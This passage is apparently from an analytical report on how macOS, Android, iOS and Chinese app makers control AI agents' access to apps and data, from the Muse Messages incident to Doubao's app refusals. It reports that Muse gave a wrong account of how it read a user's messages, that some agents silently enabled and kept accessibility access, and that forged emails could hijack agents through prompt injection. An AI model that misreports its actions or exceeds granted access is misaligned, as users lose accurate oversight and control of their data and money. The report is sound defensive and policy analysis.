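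Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether Muse could have got around macOS. Reece develops a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside the App Sandbox, and added code to it that tried to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it. Reece then tried to have the app read the database through Terminal, which might have had Full Disk Access. This brought up another prompt, which Aten would presumably have noticed. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reports that the developer Jeff Johnson also tried to reproduce the incident and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

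Aten's account does not make it entirely clear whether he granted the permission. Tom's Hardware reported that he had not. Heer reads a later article by Aten as suggesting that Aten turned the permission on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. If so, macOS may have a security flaw. The tests make it more likely that macOS had a valid grant when Muse copied the database. Turning the permission off later would not have removed anything already on Meta's servers.

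Even if Meta is right, this case raises doubts about informed consent. Aten writes about technology for a living and was using a computer he kept for testing agents, yet he apparently didn't know what he had allowed. Asking Muse didn't help, because its explanation was wrong. macOS also enforced only one of the two settings Meta described, Full Disk Access. Once the user turns that on, only Meta's software stops Muse from reading messages while the connector is off.

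### Apple's warning

On 2 October, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access so that granting it would require "very explicit user action". It said some developers were using the permission to expose mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, and that more autonomous agents would increase the risk. Apple said it wanted people to make "informed decisions about their own data and privacy".

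Apple did not mention Muse, and the problem extended to other products. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reported that OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encouraged users to turn on Full Disk Access. ETV Bharat's *Apple Plans Stricter Mac Privacy Controls Amid Growing AI Agent Risks* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's Mac app had needed it since August for an optional feature that reads and sends text messages.

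According to Gruber, an iPhone user can tap "OK" on every request and apps still won't be able to read their messages. He thinks this leads many Mac users to assume that Apple protects them in the same way, so they agree to everything and then blame Apple when an agent reads their conversations. He also worried that Apple would restrict apps too much, because several he relies on need Full Disk Access and would be much less useful if he had to approve each thing they did.

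Apple's announcement also raised a problem that better warnings can't solve. A user's messages include text written by other people, who have not agreed to let an agent read it. The owner of a Mac may be entitled to take risks with their own tax returns, but it is much less clear that they can consent on behalf of everyone who has texted them.

### Narrower grants in macOS 27.3

Apple introduced the new controls on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. It split the combined setting in two and let users limit one of them to particular apps.

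| Version | Setting for controlling other apps | Can the user limit it to chosen apps? |
|---|---|---|
| macOS 26 and earlier | Accessibility | No |
| macOS 27 to 27.2 | Device Control and Data Access | No |
| macOS 27.3 (beta) | Accessibility, for assistive technology | No |
| macOS 27.3 (beta) | System & App Protection Override, for automation and other tools | Yes |

Apple's new permission process addresses a problem that has existed since the company first opened the accessibility interface to other kinds of software. Unlike a screen reader, a bill-paying agent does not have to work in every app. Developers of assistive technology can apply for an entitlement, a right that Apple attaches to an app, to keep the old process for new installations. Backup developers can do the same for Full Disk Access, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching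 AI agents*. When most other apps request Full Disk Access, the user will get a choice of specific folders or apps.

Users can also make an app ask every time it needs access. When one app controls another through the override setting, an indicator appears in the menu bar. Some testers complained that they could not dismiss it, and one found this especially annoying for apps they had already approved, such as window managers. Apple made its earlier reminders about screen recording less frequent in 2024, as MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reported.

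Users can still grant Full Disk Access, but they must first get through some alarming screens. One warns that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. They must then review and approve a list of what the app could do, including deleting or exporting all their data and viewing hidden photos.

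The developer Wojciech Kulik argues that these warnings are misleading. The German technology site ifun.de reports in *macOS 27.3* that the new process takes nine clicks. The process also mixes what the override permission allows with what might happen if an app abused it. For example, Apple warns about personal files and bank websites, although the permission gives no direct access to protected files. Kulik is right about direct access, but an agent that can operate a browser can also operate a bank's website if the user is signed in. The warning describes an AI agent fairly well, but not a tool for arranging windows. If both produce the same red symbol, it does little to help the user tell which is dangerous.

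Developers have asked for narrower permissions instead of more warnings. Another ifun.de article, also titled *macOS 27.3*, lists their suggestions, which include read-only access, permissions that expire and a way to exclude particular folders. A file-search tool may need only the locations of files but has to request access to their contents too. These proposals would also help with agents, since an agent looking for a monthly bill needs only read access for a few minutes a month.

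Gruber had feared that Apple would overdo the new protections, but after the second beta he wrote that the changes gave users more control, and Hackett agreed. Testers who didn't want the protections found Terminal commands that turned off the warnings, the app limits and the indicator. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reported that the third beta removed some of these commands. This takes a choice away from expert users, but an agent with administrator rights could have run the same commands.

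Apple had not released macOS 27.3 by early December 2026, so most Mac users still have the single broad setting. The third public beta came out on 1 December, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026), and TecnoAndroid expected the final version later in the month.

### Agents that ask for everything

Some agent makers have been preparing to ask for broader permissions, even as Apple has been encouraging people to grant fewer. Google has built a setting for its Gemini app on the Mac that would let the agent read, change or delete files anywhere on the computer. The agent could also use the network and control apps such as Mail, Safari and Messages without asking each time. Google had not turned the setting on by October, according to ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access*.

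There is a reasonable case for letting users give an agent broad access to their files. An agent that stops for approval at every file is tiresome to use, and a person who wants it to sort ten years of documents may be happy to let it read them all. On the view that users should decide, Google is entitled to ask for that access and the user to grant it.

But a setting inside Gemini cannot override macOS. Reece's experiment suggests that the app would still need Full Disk Access to read the Messages database, whatever the user had chosen in Gemini. The user would decide separately what macOS lets the app reach and how often the agent has to ask before using that access.

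Even with full access, Gemini would ask before buying products, creating accounts, accepting legal terms or changing sensitive information about the user. But Google's software would make that check, and would first have to recognize the action. It isn't obvious, for example, that paying an existing electricity bill counts as buying a product.

### Mail but not Messages

Suppose a user of macOS 27.3 lets the agent control Mail but not Messages. The agent can find the electricity bill, but it can't open Messages to read the user's conversations with friends or any security codes the bank sends by text. A code might still appear in a notification on the screen. This is an improvement on version 27.2, where the same agent would have had access to both apps.

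The limit applies to all of Mail, though, not just messages from the electricity company. The agent can read everything in the inbox, including password-reset links, and send email in the user's name. If the bill contains a forged change of bank details, the agent reads that too. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* notes that the new controls do not prevent prompt injection.

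The agent still can't pay. If the user banks through a website, they have to add Safari to the list, and Safari may also be signed in to their health records and online shops. The macOS setting can limit the agent to Safari but not to particular websites. With the ask-each-time option, the user could find out that the agent is asking to control Safari, which they would expect during a payment. The request wouldn't show whose account is about to receive the money, and the menu bar indicator would look the same whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

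Some people will also approve the request without thinking about it. Patrick Wardle, who makes Mac security tools, said in 2025 that most Mac malware gets past TCC because the user explicitly approves it, 9to5Mac reported.

Old permissions are another weakness, because macOS 27.3 applies the new process only to new requests. An agent that received Full Disk Access in September keeps it after the update and can read the Messages database from the disk. Even if the user chose Mail but not Messages, the agent could still read the user's conversations until the user found the old permission and turned it off.

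## The case for a supervised automation channel built into the operating system

Apple's beta controls for the Mac let agents keep using the accessibility interface but limit what they can do through it. Google's Android team wants agents to stop using Android's accessibility interface and has built a separate channel for them, called Computer Control. This system framework lets an assistant operate other apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. The assistant must come preinstalled on the phone and needs the user's permission to operate other apps.

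Google can't restrict the accessibility interface much because screen readers have to work in every app. An agent that pays a bill needs access to only two apps for a few minutes. If only agents use a channel, the operating system can restrict it in ways that would make a screen reader unusable, such as limiting it to a list of permitted apps or asking the user for approval at the start of every task.

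Moving agents off the accessibility interface should also make malware easier to spot. As long as popular assistants ask for accessibility access, users get used to granting it, and a fake parcel-tracking app that asks for it won't seem unusual. If the only legitimate requests come from tools for disabled people, Android can refuse all other apps without analyzing each app's behavior.

Computer Control works with apps as they are, so agents don't have to wait for developers to publish app functions, which might take years. According to utzcoz, a developer who analysed the framework's source code, Google promised developers "agentic reach with zero code" in a February 2026 post.

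### How Android separates apps

Android gives each app its own Linux user ID at installation. The kernel then separates apps much as a shared PC separates people with different accounts, so each app can open its own private folder but not another app's. Android has done this for every app from the start, and Microsoft's agent accounts apply the same idea just to agents.

An app needs a permission for anything sensitive outside its sandbox. Google's *Preview*, a summary of rule changes for its Play app store, lists extra conditions for the last three kinds of permission in this table.

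| Kind of permission | How an app gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Automatically, at installation | Using the internet |
| Runtime (Google calls these "dangerous") | The user accepts a dialog while using the app | Reading the calendar |
| Special | The user turns it on in the system settings | Drawing over other apps |
| Signature or privileged | The app is part of the system, or the phone's maker preinstalled and approved it | Injecting input into other apps |

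Users can't grant a permission of the last kind to an app from the store, however much they trust the app. One such permission is INJECT_EVENTS, which allows input injection. The assistant on ByteDance's Doubao phone used it to operate other apps.

AccessibilityService, Android's accessibility interface for apps, doesn't fit this scheme well. The user turns it on in the settings, as with a special permission, but the app can then read other apps' windows and press their buttons, which is close to what Android otherwise reserves for system software. It was the only practical way for an ordinary app to operate other apps, so both criminals and developers of automation tools, launchers and password managers built on it.

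A typical banking scam needs only the accessibility permission. The criminal persuades the victim, often during a phone call, to install an app and turn on its accessibility service. The app can then read the victim's balance, enter a transfer and stop the victim from uninstalling it. On phones without further protection, it can also give itself more permissions by pressing "Allow" on the dialogs that request them. Google still considers abuse of the accessibility interface a primary route for fraud and scams, according to Help Net Security's *Android 17 makes it harder for spyware to cover its tracks* (2026).

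An agent could also pay the electricity bill this way, but the user would have given it access to every app on the phone, and it would keep that access after the payment.

### From declarations to a ban

Google first tried to restrict the interface in 2017. It gave developers 30 days to explain how their use of it helped disabled people, or it would remove their apps from the store. Developers described legitimate uses that had nothing to do with disability, and Google put the plan on hold that December, as Ramel reported in *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps* (2017). By the time Google tried again, many of those uses had recommended alternatives, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Password managers, for example, had gained a dedicated interface for filling in forms.

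From November 2021, Google required apps built for Android 12 to declare why they used the accessibility interface and get Google's approval. Its current rules, in *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, prohibit any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". An app may still follow a fixed script that a person wrote, such as silencing the phone whenever a meeting starts. In the policy preview, which gave 28 January 2026 as the effective date, Google described this wording as a clarification of existing rules. Google justified the ban by saying that autonomous apps could change settings without permission, get around privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. According to utzcoz, Google presented Computer Control, the replacement for agents, to developers about a month after the ban took effect, as an early preview on a few phone models.

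Distinguishing scripts from plans makes sense for oversight, because a reviewer can read a script and know what it will do, but can't know in advance what a model will do if it plans each step as it goes. However, the distinction is a store rule. Android itself doesn't check whether a tap came from a script or a model, and apps installed from elsewhere don't go through the store's review.

The rule exempts verified accessibility tools, which may act autonomously if that serves their core purpose of helping disabled people. General assistants don't qualify, even if they help some people with motor impairments. A person who can't use a touchscreen may have an especially strong reason to want an agent that pays bills, but the exemption covers such an agent only if its developer built it mainly for disabled people.

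Android itself enforces a stricter rule in Advanced Protection Mode, an optional security setting that also blocks apps from unknown sources. In Android 17, which reached Pixel phones in June 2026, this mode limits the accessibility interface to verified accessibility tools. It withdraws existing grants from other apps and prevents the user from making new ones, as The Hacker News reported while Android 17 was still in testing. Android Authority tested this with dynamicSpot, an app that displays floating notifications, in *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility*. The only way to use the app's pop-ups was to turn the whole mode off.

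Google has since made the mode less all-or-nothing. In December, it began adding an option to pause protection for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically, according to Help Net Security's *Android’s strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout* (2026). A scammer might talk a victim into using the pause, but Android also stops users from granting accessibility access during a call with an unknown contact. That restriction targets the phone call, which is probably the weakest point in the scam.

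Outside Advanced Protection, Android relies partly on detection. Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17?* (2026) describes monitoring for known patterns of malicious behaviour, including abuse of accessibility permissions. Detection has a familiar weakness, because a useful agent and a malicious app may make the same calls.

### A Computer Control session

Suppose the user asks a preinstalled assistant to find the electricity bill and pay it. The assistant needs a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, to request a session. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the request can cover up to six apps, which the assistant uses one after another, and the system allows only one active session at a time. For the bill, the assistant would list the mail and banking apps.

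Android then asks the user whether the assistant may automate those apps. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports that the setting in a beta offered "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Don't allow", with "Ask every time" as the default. A user who chooses "Always allow" saves a tap per task but will not be asked before the assistant starts an unexpected session in a banking app.

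Once the user agrees, the system creates a virtual display, touchscreen and keyboard for the assistant, and runs the apps on that display while the user uses the real screen. In the source code, utzcoz found two policies for what may open on the virtual display. The strict one allows only the apps in the request, and the looser one allows everything except the component that shows Android's permission dialogs. Under either policy, the assistant can't open one of those dialogs on its own display and press "Allow", the way malware can through the accessibility interface.

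The apps keep their data and logins, so the user may already be signed in to the banking app. This makes Computer Control far more convenient for paying the bill than a Windows agent account, which starts without the user's logins. But the virtual display only separates screens and input, so it doesn't keep the agent away from the user's money.

The assistant works through the usual loop of screenshots, taps, swipes and typing. Its screenshots show the virtual display, so they should leave out whatever the user is doing on the real one. Its taps come from input devices that the system created for this session, so Android can distinguish them from the user's. But as with other injected input, the system has only the tap's position, and would need information from the banking app to determine that the tap sent £80 to the electricity company.

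Some of the design guards against simple mistakes, such as tapping on a page that is still loading. The system signals to the assistant when the screen has probably settled after an action, using delays of two to three seconds. The user can watch a live view and take over. The beta that 9to5Google examined includes a warning, for users who open an app the assistant is using, that stopping the task may lose progress. The session closes if the assistant's process dies.

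The assistant can hand control back to the user for sensitive steps, such as confirming a transaction. The user would see the payment page, check the payee and press "Pay" themselves. Google's guide says the assistant can start this hand-over or the user can request it, but doesn't mention any system check that recognizes a payment and forces one. If a forged bill has hijacked the assistant, it may press "Pay" without stopping. Google promised in a February post that users would get an alert before sensitive tasks such as purchases, but the alert won't appear if the software that triggers it fails to recognize the task as sensitive.

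A texted security code may not help either. Android 17 keeps most apps from reading such codes for three hours, long enough for them to expire, but Help Net Security lists digital assistants among the exceptions. An assistant with access to text messages could therefore read the code the bank sent to check that a person was making the payment. A fingerprint check in the banking app would be a better barrier.

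Computer Control would still have limited the damage. The hijacked assistant could have emptied the account, but the strict policy would have stopped it from using the session to open the user's photos or change the phone's settings. An assistant using the accessibility interface could have tried both.

Companies have started with less risky tasks, where they might discover a flaw through a wrong pizza order rather than a wrong bank transfer. An assistant's developer can decide which apps it will automate, and in November 2026 Google was promoting Gemini's automation for ordering food, booking rides and making reservations in supported apps. Kumari reports in *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* that Google was expanding the feature to India, the UK and Japan, and to more Pixel and Samsung phones.

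Restricting the channel to preinstalled assistants limits a powerful permission to a few companies that users and regulators can identify. It also favours Google, which makes both Android and Gemini, and the European Union has moved to open features like these to rivals. The security argument supports having some admission process, but it doesn't by itself show that preinstallation is the right one, since a company with a poorly protected agent can still have a good commercial relationship with a phone maker.

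### AppFunctions

Android's AppFunctions lets agents call an app's functions without using the screen. A developer describes each function and its parameters, and Android adds the descriptions to an index that agents can search. On Samsung's Galaxy S26, for example, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini gets them from the Gallery app without opening it.

Suppose the mail app publishes a search function and the bank publishes one for paying bills. The assistant asks Android to run the search, and Android goes through a series of checks:

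- The calling app must be the one it claims to be, and an employer's policy must not forbid the call.
- The assistant must hold the right permission and be on a list of approved agents. Each entry on the updatable list pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so an impostor can't get in by copying the name.
- The user or the system must have granted this assistant access to this app. If the system granted it in advance, the user can still refuse.
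- The function must be turned on. Developers can turn their own functions off.

Android passes the call to the mail app only after these checks. The mail app can return just the electricity bill, which is better than giving the assistant a screenshot of the whole inbox. But access applies to each pair of assistant and app, so the checks don't stop the assistant from searching again for password-reset emails.

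The assistant then calls the bank's function with a payee and an amount. According to AOSP Books' *Chapter 50*, a guide to Android's source code, the system also gives the bank's app the assistant's name and signing details. If the forged bill has changed the account number, the bank can compare it with earlier payments to the electricity company and ask the user about the difference. With Computer Control, the bank's app would have to work from taps on its ordinary payment screen.

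Android itself could make more use of this information. In the checks that utzcoz traced, the system does not show the user the payee and amount before each call. The activity log records which assistant called which app, when, for how long and in response to what kind of request. It does not record the function or its parameters, so a user looking into a missing payment could see that Gemini called the bank's app at 9:14, but not where the money went. Android deletes entries after seven days, which may be before the user learns that the electricity company was not paid.

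AppFunctions was also still experimental in mid-2026. If the bank hasn't published a payment function, an assistant with Computer Control can use the bank's ordinary screens instead, because the two systems work independently. The safer route therefore depends on developers building functions, even though agents can often work without them.

### Switches for employers and records for users

Many employees have a work profile on their phone, a separate area for work apps and data that their employer manages. Android 17 prevents automation inside work profiles, according to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*. An assistant could pay the employee's electricity bill from their personal banking app but couldn't operate the company's accounting app on the same phone.

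On phones that an employer manages completely, automation is instead on unless an administrator turns it off. The switch is easy to miss because Google reused one that originally controlled streaming apps to nearby devices. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026) adds that Google's standard management service had no setting for it as of June, so administrators needed management software that called the Android function directly. AppFunctions has its own switch, so an employer who turns off only screen automation may leave the structured route open.

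Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported that a beta in August added an "Agents" section to Android's privacy settings, for agents that can access information or take actions within apps. Google began releasing Android 17 QPR2 to Pixel phones on 10 November, according to Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*. Google has also promised an activity record showing which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they accessed, according to Android Authority's *Android Halo is Google's new way to keep AI agents from feeling sneaky*. A list of installed agents helps users withdraw access, but they would need the activity record after something went wrong.

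The other planned feature is Android Halo, a status-bar indicator that shows when an agent is working. Sameer Samat, the president of Android, told a Google podcast host that agents would also use it to ask questions and report results, according to Sharma's *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (2026). Google planned to release Halo with an Android 17 update before the end of 2026 and to let other companies' agents connect to it, according to FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026). Halo was not among the features in Google's *December Android Drop*.

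An indicator that Android controls would show the user that a session was open even if the agent did not report it, but the messages in Halo come from the agent. Muse gave Aten a wrong explanation of how it knew about his messages, and displaying such an explanation in the status bar wouldn't make it more accurate. It is also unclear which agents Halo will cover. In July, Android Authority's *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become* (2026) pointed out that Google had not documented how a third-party agent could qualify.

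### The iPhone's narrower route

iOS also keeps each app in a sandbox, but has no equivalent of AccessibilityService for apps from the App Store. Apple builds the iPhone's screen reader, VoiceOver, and its tools for people who can't use a touchscreen. Other developers label their buttons so that these tools can use them, but no permission lets their apps read or operate another app's screen. This closes off the method that Android banking malware depends on. The price is that a blind iPhone user who dislikes VoiceOver can't install a competing screen reader, as they could on Android.

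Agents on the iPhone therefore depend mainly on actions that apps publish through App Intents, a framework Apple introduced with iOS 16 in 2022. A developer defines an action, its inputs and the code that performs it, and system features such as Siri and Shortcuts can then run the action. The developer can require the user to unlock the phone or confirm the action first. As with AppFunctions, the app receives named parameters instead of screen coordinates.

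If the mail app and the bank both publish suitable actions, Siri could find the electricity bill and pass the payee and amount to the bank, which could ask the user to confirm them. A payment to a forged account number would still go through if the user didn't notice it. If the bank publishes no payment action, Siri can't press the buttons in the bank's app, but it can open the app and leave the payment to the user, who can then check the account number.

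As on the Mac, a user who finds this too limiting can bypass the system, in this case by giving their bank password to an agent that runs on a company's servers. Google's channel has the advantage of letting the user delegate the same task on the phone, where the system can still limit the agent to two apps and end the session.

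## The case for letting apps refuse agents

When an agent pays an electricity bill, it can harm others besides the phone's owner. If the money goes to a thief, the bank may have to refund it. While looking for the bill, the agent may also read messages from friends who never agreed to that. One view is therefore that the owner's consent is not enough, and that apps holding money, messages or other people's data should also be able to refuse an agent.

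The app often has the best information for this decision. A bank, unlike Android, can tell that a tap would send money to an account the customer has never paid before. Banks also worry that a mistaken transfer may be hard to reverse and that no settled rules determine whether the bank, the user or the technology company bears the loss, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力*. Until such rules exist, a bank that can't refuse agents may have to pay for another company's errors.

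The opposing view is that an agent is just another way for people to use their own accounts. Perplexity, an AI search company, took this position when Amazon sued it in November 2025 over an agent that shopped for users. A month later, a phone in China tested both views on a much larger scale.

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE began selling the Nubia M153, a prototype for developers and industry professionals, for 3,499 yuan (about $495). The phone's Doubao assistant could carry out a spoken request across several apps, for example by placing orders, tracking parcels and replying to messages, according to Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*.

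The assistant held INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system components. An ordinary Android app can inject taps only into its own windows, but a program with this permission can inject them into any app. ByteDance needed ZTE's cooperation to get it, but neither company needed the consent of the other apps' developers.

INJECT_EVENTS covers only input, so the assistant also needed a way to see the screen. According to a developer's blog post, *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, the assistant used a second permission that lets a program capture even windows that apps have hidden from ordinary screenshots. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that the phone uploaded screen images at each step of a task so that a model on ByteDance's servers could plan the next one.

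Within two days, users reported that WeChat, the Tencent app that much of China uses for messages and payments, had logged them out after the assistant tried to operate it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. Apps from Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed prompts to turn the assistant off before continuing. Several Alibaba apps, including the shopping app Taobao, then blocked logins from the phone even when users opened them by hand, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). The payment app Alipay also blocked it.

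ByteDance backed down on 5 December and stopped the assistant from operating banking and payment apps, collecting rewards that apps offer to real users, and playing some ranked games, according to ChinaZ's *豆包手机助手调整AI操作手机能力*. The last restriction protects other players, who haven't agreed to compete against a machine. ByteDance also asked for clear rules instead of blanket bans and, according to China Daily (2025), for protection of users' lawful right to use AI.

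### Security or traffic

WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security and risk controls. This is plausible for the first few days, because such controls are meant to detect bots and stolen accounts, and software-generated taps on an unfamiliar phone could easily resemble either. But Tencent's opposition soon became deliberate. In January 2026, its chairman, Ma Huateng, told staff that sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud was extremely unsafe and irresponsible, according to World Journal's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式*.

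Doubao's team denied any hacking. It said the assistant operated the phone only with the user's authorization and left payments and identity checks to the user. It also said it encrypted screen content when sending it to the cloud, and did not store it there or train models on it. Users and app makers could not easily check what happened on ByteDance's servers. Sacks describes a viral video in which a user's bank balance appeared on other devices signed in to Doubao. If the video was accurate, the balance had left the phone, whether or not ByteDance trained on it.

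In February, other videos purportedly showed malicious emails and texts misdirecting the assistant. ByteDance called the risk exaggerated, said it had strengthened its protections, and added that the attack worked only if the user asked the assistant to look at the malicious message, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞，豆包：惡意傳播並誇大風險*. That isn't very reassuring, because a user who asks an agent to find an electricity bill is asking it to read email from outsiders.

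Critics accused the app companies of using security as an excuse to protect their traffic. A shopping app charges merchants for prominent positions in its search results. If an agent does the searching and comparing, merchants have less reason to pay and may advertise through the agent instead. Wan points out in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that ByteDance also runs its own shopping and advertising businesses, so rivals that allowed its agent would be giving a competitor access to their apps.

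### Asking the apps

ByteDance adopted a formal procedure for refusals in September 2026, when it launched a consumer version of the assistant on a new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. Its Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) lets developers refuse automation for a whole app or only for certain pages or actions, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. A bank could let the assistant look up a balance but not make a transfer, for example, though many companies refused all automation.

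By mid-October, Wan counted 155 apps that had refused the assistant (Yicai Global counted 151). Tencent, Alibaba and their affiliates accounted for 89 of the 155. A week later the total reached 166, and ByteDance itself barred the assistant from banking, payment and credit apps, Lianhe Zaobao reported. ByteDance thereby accepted the strongest part of the apps' case, at least for the time being. Users would have to pay an electricity bill themselves, though the assistant might still find it for them.

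The list supports both explanations for the refusals. It includes DeepSeek and Kimi, two AI apps that compete with Doubao and don't hold customers' money, so fear of fraud is unlikely to be their main reason. It also includes banks and China's three largest telecom operators, which have much less advertising to protect. The list doesn't include developers' reasons for refusing, and a company like Tencent probably has both motives.

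Refusing an agent can also affect people who aren't using it. On 24 September, owners of the NaviX Ultra phone reported that the Tencent game Honor of Kings had logged them out. Doubao said its assistant hadn't operated any Tencent games, and the cause remained unconfirmed. If the game was reacting to the phone itself, these owners lost access because of software they weren't using at the time.

Chinese authorities have moved towards dual authorization, which requires consent from both the user and the app. On the day the first Doubao phone went on sale, a standards committee released guidelines saying that agents should not get around an app's verification by imitating a user. The industry ministry followed with a notice on 6 November 2026. According to ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, app stores must urge developers to declare by electronic signature whether they agree to let agents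 call their apps, and agents may not force access to an app without that consent.

The ministry's rule differs from ByteDance's mainly in how it treats developers who don't reply:

| Rule | Developer refuses | Developer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SAEP, first 30 days | No automation | No automation |
| SAEP, from mid-October 2026 | No automation | ByteDance gradually allows automation, depending on risk |
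| Ministry notice, November 2026 | No forced access | No forced access |

This difference matters because most small developers will probably never reply. Under SAEP, an agent could eventually work in their apps anyway, but the ministry's rule makes it wait for a signature, even if the app only shows bus times. None of the four tasks ITHome lists requires a developer to justify a refusal, so the rule protects a bank worried about fraud and a shop worried about advertising equally.

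The notice also calls for each agent to have a unique identity code. An app that received this code could accept one agent and refuse another, without guessing from the pattern of taps whether an agent was present. Zhou (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the ministry says it wants to encourage innovation, protect users and build trust in agents.

### WeChat's own terms

Tencent has not refused agents altogether. In June 2026, it let developers of mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, start connecting their services to AI. The first testers included the retailer JD.com and the ride-hailing company Didi. Tencent was also working with phone makers such as Honor on a system that lets a phone's assistant call some of WeChat's functions with authorization, according to udn's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. The phone's agent communicates with Tencent's agent, so it doesn't have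 to press buttons on WeChat's screen.

Like Android's AppFunctions, this could let an agent send one message without giving it the whole conversation history. It also lets Tencent choose which agents to allow and which functions they can use.

Other companies have shown that agents can do a lot with apps' permission. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, signed agreements with nearly a hundred companies, including Alipay and the travel company Ctrip, for an agent that handles tickets, travel and local services. Another udn article, *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*, reports that people in the industry expect such low-risk services to open to agents first, while payments and social contacts stay mostly closed.

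Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, told the university that agents and apps might have to coexist through paid interfaces and revenue sharing. These arrangements could make up for some lost advertising revenue, but a new agent company would have to negotiate with every large app before it had many users to offer.

### Signal's objection

An agent can compromise the privacy of a messaging app just by reading the screen. Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in the conversation can decrypt them. But the recipient's phone has to display the message in readable form, and an agent built into the operating system can read it there. If the agent sends a screenshot to a model in the cloud, another company receives text that Signal designed its service to keep even from itself.

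Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, warned at the SXSW conference in 2025 that agents threatened to "break the blood-brain barrier between the application layer and the OS layer", Sacks reports. An app relies on the operating system to keep other programs away from its data, but it has no comparable protection from the operating system itself, which displays the app's windows and passes it the user's taps.

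A recipient's agent might read a whole conversation to find one address. Recipients could always photograph or forward a message themselves, but they would have to decide to do so for that particular message. The sender also has no way of knowing whether the agent kept a copy, even if the message was set to disappear after a day.

WeChat can negotiate with phone makers because hardly anyone in China would buy a phone without it. Signal has much less bargaining power. Google's Computer Control can operate apps whose developers have done nothing to support it, and a European decision on Android deals with whether developers may opt out. In the meantime, an app can use several technical defences.

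### Hiding the screen or refusing to run

An Android app can mark a window as secure, which makes it appear blank in screenshots, recordings and shared screens. An agent that works from images can't read the window. Signal's Windows app has used a similar method since 2025 to keep its messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes regular screenshots.

On Android, a screen reader can still read the text in a secure window, because it uses the accessibility tree. But a blind person can't share that window with a sighted helper or use a tool that describes an unlabelled picture in it. When Signal introduced its Windows setting, it warned that some screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly, and it let users turn the setting off. Hiding windows may also favour the phone maker's chosen assistant. If Doubao's assistant has the capture permission the blog post describes, it can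 see windows that a rival from the app store cannot.

A more selective option is to mark individual controls as sensitive. Since Android 14, a developer can make a "Pay" button available only to accessibility services that declare themselves tools for disabled people. A blind customer's screen reader can still find the button, but a general agent using the accessibility interface can't. This defence probably harms disabled users the least, but it doesn't help someone with a motor impairment who relies on a general agent. Competing agents also have to find another way to operate the button, and the marking can't stop an assistant that works from images and injects taps.

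An app's bluntest defence is to refuse to run while another app's accessibility service is active. Banks have good reasons to be suspicious of these services. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones with AI agents, which found that the agents turned on accessibility access without telling users and that some left it on after booking a ride. Standard Chartered in Hong Kong tells owners of Honor phones how to turn off accessibility access for risky apps they have downloaded.

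A blind customer may need the accessibility service to read such instructions, which a sighted customer can follow in a minute. The bank can exempt the phone's built-in screen reader, but people who depend on a different one are locked out until the bank exempts that too, and the developer of a new screen reader would have to persuade each bank to exempt it. An assistant with the INJECT_EVENTS permission would pass the same check because it doesn't need an accessibility service.

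## The case against letting operating-system vendors choose which agents get access

An app can try to block agents, but the phone's maker and the operating-system vendor decide which agents get deep access. Google, which makes Gemini, allows only preinstalled assistants to use Computer Control on Android. Someone who prefers Claude or ChatGPT can install it from the app store, but it can't use Computer Control to pay their electricity bill.

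The European Commission, the EU's executive, argues that a company shouldn't decide which of its competitors get access to the device. In July 2026 it ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants and limited the grounds on which Google can refuse them.

### A vendor with its own assistant

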